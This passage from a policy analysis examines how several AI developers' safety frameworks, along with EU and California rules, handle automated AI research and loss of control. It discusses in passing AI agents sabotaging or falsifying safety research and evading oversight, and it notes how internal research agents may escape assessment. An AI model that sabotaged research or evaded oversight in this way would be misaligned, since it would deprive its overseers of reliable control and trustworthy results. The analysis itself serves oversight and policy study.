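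1. It lists the capabilities that could become catastrophic. METR's list has help with chemical and biological weapons, advanced hacking, and automated AI research that could outpace safety work.
2. It starts cheap tests immediately. A model counts as "pre-frontier" while it stays below set scores on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also stay below a set score on a benchmark for each danger, and the company must not have trained it specially on biological or chemical data.
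3. It forecasts how much more computing power a model would need to exceed those scores, and consults an outside auditor every three to six months.
4. As soon as a model fails any of the conditions, full testing begins. The company repeats it at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested.

At the full stage, the company must publish a plan for keeping its alignment methods (techniques for making models behave as intended) in step with capabilities before it uses a model that can automate AI research, even internally. It also needs a safety case that the model will not, for example, sabotage safety research. Its security must be able to stop theft by state hackers. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it halts frontier development until it can.

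Four weeks is far too short to build that kind of security from scratch, so a company would need to prepare while its models were still passing the inexpensive tests. The forecasts are meant to give it time to do so. METR warns that even this stage may not be enough for developers of the most advanced models, and it later published a separate example framework for them that includes loss of control among its main risk categories (METR, 2025).

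Adding a preliminary test for AI research would require little new work from G42. Its framework already includes preliminary tests for biology, using LAB-Bench, and for hacking, using Cybench and eyeballvul. METR's template suggests the same three benchmarks, but it also suggests a test for AI research, either the programming test LiveCodeBench or a machine learning test such as MLE-bench Lite. G42's framework has no equivalent. METR may have recommended such a test during its work with G42, but neither has said so publicly.

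G42 would also have to commit itself to numbers. SaferAI points out that G42 names its benchmarks without specifying what score would be worrying.

A company can save more money by relying on others' tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "relative" assessments, which compare a new model with one already evaluated. If the new model does consistently worse on the relevant benchmarks, the company can infer that it is probably less dangerous. METR's template also allows this kind of argument. The inference is less reliable if a model is unusually good at one thing, so the comparison should include AI research tasks as well as general knowledge.

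The benchmarks in METR's cheap tests are only rough indicators of dangerous ability, and a model that is good at short programming problems may be poor at research. METR accepts this and recommends setting the threshold scores low, so that mistakes lead to unnecessary testing more often than to missed dangers.

The other weakness is that the scores go out of date. METR suggests setting the general threshold below the best models of early 2024, and one of its reference points is GPT-4o's 76.6% on a mathematics benchmark. Many models well below today's frontier can beat that score. If G42 had adopted these levels in February 2025, it would probably be doing full tests by now.

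A company in that position would be tempted to raise the threshold as the leading models improved. If it did, it would always count as behind, however dangerous its own models became. It should raise the threshold only if it has evidence that models at the higher level are still safe.

Early warnings that take little effort to produce are useful to leading developers too. In a post it updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was adding "tracked capability levels" below its existing thresholds in some domains to help it spot risks sooner.

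### Delaying the tests or delaying the mention

A company like G42 can reasonably delay expensive tests of research automation while cheap ones show that its models are far from dangerous, but leaving the risk out of the framework in the meantime is much harder to justify. The company could include it in a few sentences without knowing exactly where the final threshold should be. Meta already does this for several risks that it considers too new to test properly.

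A sceptic could argue that merely mentioning a risk achieves nothing and may earn a company undeserved credit. G42's record supports this, since it named the risk of autonomous operation in February 2025 and seems to have added nothing about it to the framework in the 22 months since. A useful mention therefore has to include a trigger. For example, G42 could promise to begin full testing for AI research automation when one of its models reaches a stated score on a machine learning benchmark, or on a fixed date if that comes first. The date would still trigger testing if the benchmark turned out to be a bad one.

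## NVIDIA: judging risk by what a product is used for

NVIDIA is best known for its chips, but it also develops language models, robot software and driving systems, and lets anyone download many of its models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. The latest version seems to be the one that applies from August 2025. G42 named autonomous AI as a possible addition to its framework, but NVIDIA never mentions AI research automation and gives no reason for leaving it out.

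Any reason therefore has to be inferred. NVIDIA writes that frontier models "are not currently under development" at the company, and it judges a model largely by the product it will become part of. This suggests that NVIDIA considers research automation a problem for whoever builds the most advanced models. It probably didn't overlook the subject, because its framework cites the 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements*, and METR notes that this edition already discussed thresholds for automated AI research.

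NVIDIA's newer work on risk also starts with how customers use models. In October 2026 it published guidance with Microsoft for companies that deploy downloadable models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces the guidance as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. The guidance also covers serious harm. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (Scale AI, 2026) describes making NVIDIA's Nemotron language models safer in four of the guidance's risk areas, and gives the example of a user who asks how to cause an accident at a chemical plant. In that example, the danger still comes from someone using a finished model.

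### How NVIDIA scores a product

NVIDIA begins with a preliminary assessment while it is designing a product. It scores the model from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria, and the highest score becomes the model's risk level.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, machine translation | Responds to requests through an interface |
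| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

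For example, a model that recognises objects is fairly low-risk when it monitors stock in a shop, but riskier when it identifies surgical instruments. At the two lowest risk levels, engineers only have to document their test results. At level 4, the model needs a detailed assessment and a business unit leader's approval, and at level 5 an independent committee must approve the assessment.

In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA describes how the product will be used, identifies the hazards and scores each one. It then adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. The scores run from 1 to 64:

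Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. The most probable hazards get only four times the weight of the least probable, so unlikely hazards still count. But the formula has no term for the number of people harmed, and it gives gradual harm a lower score.

Suppose two hazards have a medium probability (3), are hard to detect (1) and occur at random (2). The first is sudden but intermittent, so it scores 3 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 27. The second is permanent but gradual, so it scores 3 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 2) = 22.5. This ranking makes more sense for a car, where a sudden fault leaves no time to brake, than for a laboratory whose staff slowly lose track of what their AI systems are doing. Still, a gradual and permanent harm can score as much as 40, so the formula alone would not cause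 research automation to be overlooked.

For ordinary products, NVIDIA uses a list of hazards built from incident reports, market data and consultation. For frontier models, it adds cyber offence, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Unlike Cohere, which objects to speculation, NVIDIA accepts that frontier models call for considering "speculative risks that may or may not be present in the model".

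NVIDIA's lack of frontier models can't fully explain the omission either, because it would be an equally good reason to leave out the four hazards NVIDIA does list. The difference may be who causes the harm, since customers and attackers can use a finished model to hack, build weapons, manipulate people or discriminate, while automating AI research is something a developer does itself.

### Scoring an AI researcher

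NVIDIA's table of intended uses doesn't include AI research. If NVIDIA built an agent to design and run experiments for its next language model, the nearest match would probably be "no intended industry", which scores 1. The agent would probably score at least 4 for its capabilities, and 4 or 5 for autonomy, depending on how closely people supervise it. The preliminary assessment would work well in this case, because the highest score counts and NVIDIA would have to do a detailed assessment.

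The detailed assessment would be less useful, because assessors working from the four frontier hazards would ask whether the agent could write malware or produce discriminatory text, but not how much it could speed up AI research. NVIDIA suggests a coding benchmark, MBPP, but would adapt it to look for malicious code.

NVIDIA can also lower a model from level 5 to level 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and technically restricting it to those conditions. A general chatbot becomes safer if it can only answer questions about bank accounts, but a research agent restricted to training language models would still be doing the work that causes concern. At level 4, a business unit leader would decide whether to approve the agent, and that leader might be the person who wanted the research to go faster.

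NVIDIA does suggest some controls in its framework that would help, such as limiting a model's ability to set its own sub-goals, use tools or carry out long tasks, and keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions. But a research agent is valuable because it can do long tasks with tools, so its developer has a strong motive not to apply these limits.

NVIDIA might also never assess the agent, because its assessment process is for products. It records the results in model cards, which help customers integrate a model safely, and when a product's risk level rises, it applies the stricter rules before releasing the new version. A research agent that never leaves the company has no customers or release date. NVIDIA could use it for a year to develop a new model, and only the new model would go through the process. The assessors would examine what that model might do when customers use it,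 but it would matter more how much of the research people had checked and whether the agent had interfered with it.

A framework built around customers therefore misses much of the risk, because a developer's own staff use the research agent before there is a product to assess. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, covers this period. According to the National Law Review, the law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

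### IBM and Samsung

IBM takes a similar view of its business. Its February 2025 summary of how it governs AI, *Trustworthy AI at scale*, calls AI "a tool that performs according to how it is developed, trained, tuned, and used" (IBM, 2025). IBM describes its customers as governments and companies in areas such as finance, telecommunications and healthcare. The summary lists no severe risks and sets no thresholds, so research automation is only one of many omissions.

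Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is about AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung tests its models for problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthfulness, compares them with reference models and has testers attack them. Samsung presents the framework on its *AI Ethics* page as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate pledge that calls for a framework on severe risks.

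Neither company gives a reason for omitting research automation. Samsung's omission is easier to defend, because a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to carry out a research programme.

### The argument for leaving it to the leaders

A company behind the leaders can make a good case for ignoring research automation. Its models mostly have abilities that the leaders' models have already shown and others have already tested. If it automates its research, it will only reach more of these known abilities sooner. Automated research would get out of control first at the leading companies, and the people best placed to notice work there.

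NVIDIA's own products can hurt people today. The company treats the software that lets a self-driving vehicle perceive its surroundings as level 3 even when it works perfectly, because a mistake could kill someone. A safety engineer who spends a month measuring whether a mediocre language model can do AI research has a month less to work on the vehicle. This argument is stronger than Cohere's appeal to its business customers because it also explains why NVIDIA's own researchers pose little danger, since their models aren't good enough to do AI research.

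However, the argument holds only if the company is well behind and a company in that position cannot do much to speed up AI progress. It also works better for some dangers than for others. Being behind makes unfamiliar abilities less of a concern, but an agent that falsifies a company's safety results is a problem for that company even if a rival has a better agent.

### How far behind is NVIDIA?

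NVIDIA defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Under this definition, a company could match every leading model a week after that model's release without ever building a frontier model. The framework doesn't explain how NVIDIA would measure the gap between its models and the leading ones.

NVIDIA now describes its work differently. In March 2026, it launched a collaboration to build next-generation frontier AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) called Nemotron 3 Ultra a "frontier-scale" language model when it released the model in June. On December 1, it announced Nemotron 4 Super, which is due in early 2027, and promised "frontier accuracy" on work including coding. Companies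 use "frontier" loosely in marketing, and these systems may not meet the framework's strict definition, but the descriptions make the 2025 statement a weak basis for leaving the subject out in 2027.

NVIDIA's training runs are probably still well below the largest. The full name of Nemotron 3 Ultra indicates that it has 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). The model would need about

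10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 300 trillion tokens

to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level above which SB 53 counts a model as frontier, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Developers have usually reported training on tens of trillions. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, and the size of a training run is only a rough guide to ability, but it supports the view that NVIDIA is behind.

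A company's lag in AI research can also be larger or smaller than its lag in other skills. A developer would have to compare its models with the leaders' on research tasks, as Meta did with Muse Spark, before it could say that research automation was a concern only for other companies. Even then, a lag gives only temporary protection, because time horizons are growing so quickly.

In December 2026, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). NVIDIA has therefore accepted at least one safety duty on the same timetable as the leading developers, which is hard to reconcile with treating research automation as a concern only for them.

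### Automating research from behind

A company behind the leaders can rent their models to automate its own research, and this matters even if it never catches up. Suppose it is g months behind, and rented agents make its research s times as fast. It will then reach the leaders' present level in

g ÷ s months

A company 12 months behind the leaders would match today's best models in eight months if agents made its research 1.5 times as fast. The leaders could use the same agents, or better ones, and stay ahead. But the company would have four fewer months than it had counted on to prepare for models that capable.

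NVIDIA's engineers already hand some of their work to AI agents. TechNews' *黃仁勳：輝達工程師更愛開發 AI 代理，勝過寫 Python 程式* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said they now prefer building agents to writing Python and spend less time on code. Huang's company sells the chips that run such agents, so he is not a neutral source, and spending less time on code does not necessarily mean faster research.

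Burt's *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is also using AI agents to speed up chip engineering. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that it runs its own Vera processors alongside them. NVIDIA may matter most to research automation through its chips, although most discussion of the subject is about software. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline model, doubling computing power raises research input by 2^(2/3) − 1, or 59%, more than twice the gain from doubling the number of researchers. A company that supplies better chips could therefore speed up every laboratory that buys them, whatever the quality of its own language models.

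The effect would be slow, because factories still have to make the chips. If a new chip takes a year to design and another year to manufacture and install, agents that halve the design time would shorten the total from 24 months to 18, and even instant design would leave 12 months. So automating chip design is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in AI progress. Still, the claim that a company selling tools adds little risk is weaker for NVIDIA than for almost any other developer.

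### When other people can download the model

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company publishes its Nemotron models together with the datasets, training recipes and reinforcement-learning environments used to build them. Each environment is a set of practice tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. Someone who wanted to automate AI research could download a model and have it work on improving a copy of itself, with much of the necessary material already available. The scoring would be especially useful because current models seem to do their best research when they get quick, clear feedback.

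NVIDIA has few ways to stop this after release. Its framework suggests limiting the number of requests, checking the identity of heavy users and withdrawing a model that people misuse. These measures work when customers use the model on NVIDIA's computers, but not when they have their own copy. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer opportunities to reduce the risks of downloadable models. If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, it plans to restrict access to the weights at first. But since research automation is not on its list of hazards, an improvement in research ability might not lead NVIDIA to restrict access.

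There are good reasons to publish models anyway. IBM argues that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and outside safety researchers need models they can examine. A release also adds little danger if equally capable models are already available to download. NVIDIA could reasonably use that argument for a particular model, but only after comparing the model's research ability with that of the alternatives. If it released a model that was better at AI research than any other downloadable model, everyone relying on weaker ones would immediately have access to a more capable one.

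### Lighter tests for weaker models

Samsung promises to prevent risks "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose", and NVIDIA calls its own approach proportionate. This principle is a good reason for a company behind the leaders to do less testing for research automation. NVIDIA doesn't need to recruit dozens of experts for every new version of Nemotron. It could run each model and the best one already available to download on a few AI research tasks, and test further only if its own model scored higher or nearly as high. METR's template for developers behind the frontier works in a similar way.

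A company's duties should also depend on how it uses AI, including models it did not build. Before letting an agent run experiments, NVIDIA could record which model the agent uses, what it may do without approval and who checks the results. It could also add AI research to the uses covered by its preliminary assessment and apply that assessment to internal tools. These changes would fit its existing method and cost little.

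Proportionality would justify saying nothing only for a company that builds small, specialised models and doesn't let AI agents run its AI research, because such a company has little to test. Samsung's on-device models may well be small and specialised, but a framework about those models cannot show whether its engineers let AI agents run its AI research. Even a company that met both conditions could say so in a sentence, which would give outsiders something to check if its work changed.

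NVIDIA doesn't fit that description. It builds general-purpose models for agents, uses agents in its own engineering and publishes much of what others would need to continue the work. It could start with Nemotron 4 Super and, before releasing the model in early 2027, compare its ability to do AI research with that of existing downloadable models.

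## xAI and Naver: no reason given, and who requires one

In METR's December 2025 comparison, xAI and Naver were the only developers whose frameworks covered loss of control but not AI research automation. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but neither new version covers research automation, and neither company has explained why. Since they have given no argument to test, it is more useful to ask what the lack of an explanation might mean and whether anyone can require the companies to give one.

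### What xAI and Naver have published

xAI, which develops the Grok models, came close to the subject in the framework it wrote to comply with California law. xAI (2025) dated that version December 30, 2025, and divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. It also listed information it might publish, including the share of its code that its models generate "or other potential metrics related to AI research and development automation". It attached no threshold to these figures.

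The line is missing from the next version, which took effect on June 30, 2026. xAI (2026) now covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In both versions, xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". That is the nearest thing to a reason in either version for excluding AI research automation, but it can't explain the exclusion, because xAI includes loss of control anyway.

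Naver is a South Korean internet company that develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. Its *AI Safety Framework* (2024) defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver planned to assess its most capable models for this every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It put off addressing "future AI" until the capabilities of such systems became clearer, and did not mention research automation. In a blog post that August, Naver (2024) described the danger as people giving AI too much power or leaving decisions to it altogether. A laboratory that let AI agents run its research would fit that description, although Naver did not make the connection.

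Naver suggested estimating a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. Automated research could make that estimate too low. If AI agents made Naver's training methods six times as efficient, its next model could be as good as one trained with six times the computing power, but the estimate would not change. Naver would still carry out its quarterly assessment, though this would help only if the assessment covered research ability.

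On July 7, 2026, Naver dropped loss of control from its safety framework altogether. The new version, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), sorts risks into nine categories by combining three groups Naver wants to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver writes that it built these categories on the misuse risks in its first framework, but does not mention what happened to the other half of that framework, which covered loss of control.

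Naver does explain why it now concentrates on services. Its products increasingly combine several models, some of them from other companies, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, also regulates AI partly by how people use it. These are good reasons to assess services, but Naver could have done so while continuing to assess models for loss of control.

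Under the new method, Naver would probably give an internal research agent little attention. Naver first checks whether a service belongs to a high-risk area under the AI Basic Act. If it doesn't, Naver considers how widely people use it and how strongly it affects them. An agent that a few dozen engineers use to train models has a narrow scope and little direct effect on the public, so Naver would probably put it in the lowest category, where the company sets some safety measures and then deals with problems after launch.

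### What the silence might mean

A company that never mentions research automation may think it has covered the subject under loss of control, may have judged it unimportant, or may never have considered it.

xAI had at least heard of it, since it named research automation in December 2025. That doesn't mean it later made a decision to leave it out. The June version has no list of information that xAI might publish, so the line about research automation may have disappeared only because the whole list did.

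xAI may well regard the subject as part of loss of control. It borrowed its definition of the term from the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code continues with a list of possible causes, including self-improvement and AI "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". xAI left that list out, whereas METR kept it in its example framework for leading developers, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). A shorter definition can still cover the same dangers. But Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that policymakers have no shared understanding of what "loss of control" denotes, so the term alone can't settle what xAI meant.

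The tests are better evidence than the definition. For loss of control, xAI describes measuring deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), trying out agents in sealed environments, and tracking hacking ability. A model could become far better at AI research without becoming more deceptive, more flattering or better at hacking, so these tests would probably miss the improvement even if xAI thinks it has covered research automation.

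The most likely explanation for Naver's omission changed over time. When Naver published its first framework in June 2024, Google DeepMind's threshold for machine learning research was exactly a month old, and Naver may not have thought about the subject. That explanation is less plausible for the 2026 version, because Naver says it has kept refining its framework in step with global developments. It may now consider the risk irrelevant to a company that builds services. It writes that AI safety is "moving beyond theoretical discussion", which suggests some impatience with dangers that nobody has yet seen. But this inference rests on one phrase in an introduction, and Naver could reasonably reject it.

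### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected about 5 to 15 companies to be covered, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

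Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a signatory must identify the risks of a model:

1. It lists the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk and where it might come from.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
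4. It adds four risks whatever the outcome of the first three steps: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

AI research automation comes up in the second step. The Code lists 14 capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, and "capabilities to automate AI research and development" is the eleventh. Self-improvement is part of the tenth. Signatories must therefore consider research automation, but they do not have to set a threshold for it or treat it as a separate risk.

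The Code also describes features that help make a risk systemic, including that it can outpace attempts to reduce it, that it can trigger other risks, and that its effects are hard to reverse. The three leading developers fear that the risks of automated research have all of these features. A signatory that followed the steps carefully would find it somewhat hard to conclude that research automation deserved no attention.

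Signatories must also explain themselves, but mostly to the European AI Office, which supervises them. Before releasing a model, they send the Office a report that describes how they identified the risks and justifies accepting those that remain. The report must also outline how they plan to improve the model over the following six months and mention any other AI systems that will help. This comes close to requiring them to disclose research automation. Whenever a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why.

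The Code gives regulators, but not readers of the public framework, a way to obtain a reason. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. xAI may therefore have given the AI Office a full account of how it treats research automation without outsiders knowing.

The table uses the list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

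| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Research automation in its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Named |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Named |
| Cohere | Yes | Left out, with a stated reason |
| xAI | Yes, but not the other two chapters | Left out, no reason given |
| IBM | Yes | No list of severe risks |
| Meta, Magic | Not listed | Named |
| G42, NVIDIA, Naver, Samsung | Not listed | Left out, no specific reason given |

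Cohere and xAI have signed the chapter but don't name the risk, while Meta and Magic name it even though they haven't signed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers without systemic-risk models may also sign, so a signature does not show that the chapter's duties currently apply to a company. A company that has a systemic-risk model but hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

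If Cohere builds a model that the Act covers, its February 2025 framework will not be enough. Cohere leaves out biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, along with research automation, because it considers these risks speculative. The Code does not allow signatories to leave out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for that reason. It invokes the precautionary principle where the science is too weak for a complete assessment, and calls for signatories to consider where research is heading.

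NVIDIA may be closer to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations than to California's threshold of 10²⁶. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra model would need roughly 300 trillion tokens of training to reach California's threshold but about 30 trillion to reach the EU's, and 30 trillion is within the range that developers usually report. The estimate is too rough to show whether the model exceeds the EU's threshold, but NVIDIA could plausibly have to assess systemic risks in Europe while remaining exempt from California's framework rules.

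The Code also makes some allowance for companies that are behind. A signatory can skip some of the work if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on the relevant benchmarks and the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. It must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. It normally will if the reference model is one of its own earlier models or one whose parameters it can examine. This condition would be much harder to meet with a rival's closed model, so a company cannot skip assessing research automation just because the leaders have tested a stronger model.

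The European Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). xAI's current framework took effect about a month earlier.

### What California asks for

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) reports. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

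The law requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. xAI writes that its December 2025 framework complies with the law, so it evidently expects to be covered. NVIDIA and Naver earn far more than $500 million, so whether they are covered depends on how much computing power they have used in training. A smaller company such as Cohere might be exempt on either ground.

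A large developer must describe how it assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, this includes the thresholds it uses and how it incorporates standards and best practices. A California Assembly analysis of the bill gives the definition of catastrophic risk. A model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

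- It gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Automating AI research is not one of the three, so a framework that never mentions it can probably comply. Research automation could lead to any of them, but the law does not require developers to trace a catastrophe back to its causes. The requirement of a single incident also excludes the slower danger of testing falling further behind with each new model, at least until something goes badly wrong.

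The best argument against this reading comes from the law's rule on internal use. If a company's agents do most of its research, the company could hardly assess the risk that they get around oversight without considering that research. But it could satisfy the rule's wording with a general promise. In December, xAI promised to review risks "like oversight evasion" before using a model widely inside the company, but did not say what the model would do there.

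California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Dropping a figure that xAI had only said it might publish would probably not count as a material change. Dropping loss of control, as Naver did, probably would if the law applied to Naver. The rule does not require a company to explain why it left a risk out from the beginning, because that is not a modification.

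The penalties may discourage companies from adding research automation to their frameworks. As Skadden notes, a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not comply with its own framework. California's attorney general can therefore enforce a threshold for research automation only if the company has set one. A million dollars is a small sum for a developer of this size, but its lawyers may still prefer not to make the commitment.

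### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Where the law does not require companies to give a public reason, they may still give one to protect their reputations. The most detailed attempt to apply reputational pressure is SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which criticised G42 for its vague conditions for adding risks. The study scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

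They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical or premature. Seven developers now name research automation in their frameworks, so this argument applies to the five that do not. It is weaker for companies with much smaller research staffs.

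xAI, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less on the criterion about justifying excluded risks, while G42 did comparatively well with 25%. Cohere's low score is surprising because it gave the most explicit reason of any of these companies for excluding AI research automation. Readers learn less about this exclusion from G42's general rule for choosing risks. The criterion evidently measures something other than whether a reader can find a reason, so a low score does not mean that a company gave none.

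Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. This matters for xAI and Naver because a company with no process for finding new risks is more likely to miss one by accident.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers xAI but not Naver, Cohere, G42 or NVIDIA. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F overall, with a D for its safety framework and a D- for risk assessment. The index describes "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, gives the lack of data on AI research and development as its example, and recommends that xAI start testing for it. It praises Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research.

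The panel used evidence collected up to June 3, so it could not consider the framework that xAI put into effect at the end of that month. The new version would not have filled this gap. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. xAI did not return the survey. Its overall grade may partly reflect this, but the missing research data is a separate and more specific complaint.

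### Good documents and good conduct

Scores like these can reward companies for what they write instead of what they do. A developer that publishes an admirable framework and ignores it could outscore one that tests its models thoroughly but publishes very little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

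Evidence supports this objection. The Future of Life Institute found that the four companies with its highest grades for safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause development unilaterally. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

The index tries to avoid the problem by grading risk assessment on tests that companies have carried out, but the grades still depend largely on what companies disclose. When the index reports that xAI has no data on AI research, a grader outside the company can't tell whether xAI never ran the tests or ran them and kept the results private.

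That difficulty is also the best reply to the objection. A written reason gives other people something to check, even if it does not make the company behave well. Cohere wrote in 2025 that it would not focus on speculative risks, so anyone can compare that judgement with what models have since learned to do in AI research. Nobody can do the same for Naver, because it never recorded a judgement. In a few years, even Naver's own staff may be unable to tell whether their predecessors rejected loss of control or overlooked it while reorganising the framework around services.

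Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that without a record of what changed in a revision and why, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Naver's deletion of loss of control from its framework could be either.

Requiring a developer to explain every omission would go too far, because there are too many risks it could leave out. A short common list would keep the task manageable. The EU Code already has one, with 14 capabilities, and a developer could publish a sentence or two about each capability it had left out. Some of these explanations would be uninformative, but regulators and journalists could see them and ask for more detail.

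xAI could start by restoring the line it removed and publishing the figures. The share of code that models write is a poor measure of how much they speed up research, since Demirer and colleagues found that a great deal of extra code led to only slightly more software. But if xAI reported that share every six months, together with the share of experiments its models ran without human help, readers could at least see whether research automation was still a minor matter at the company.
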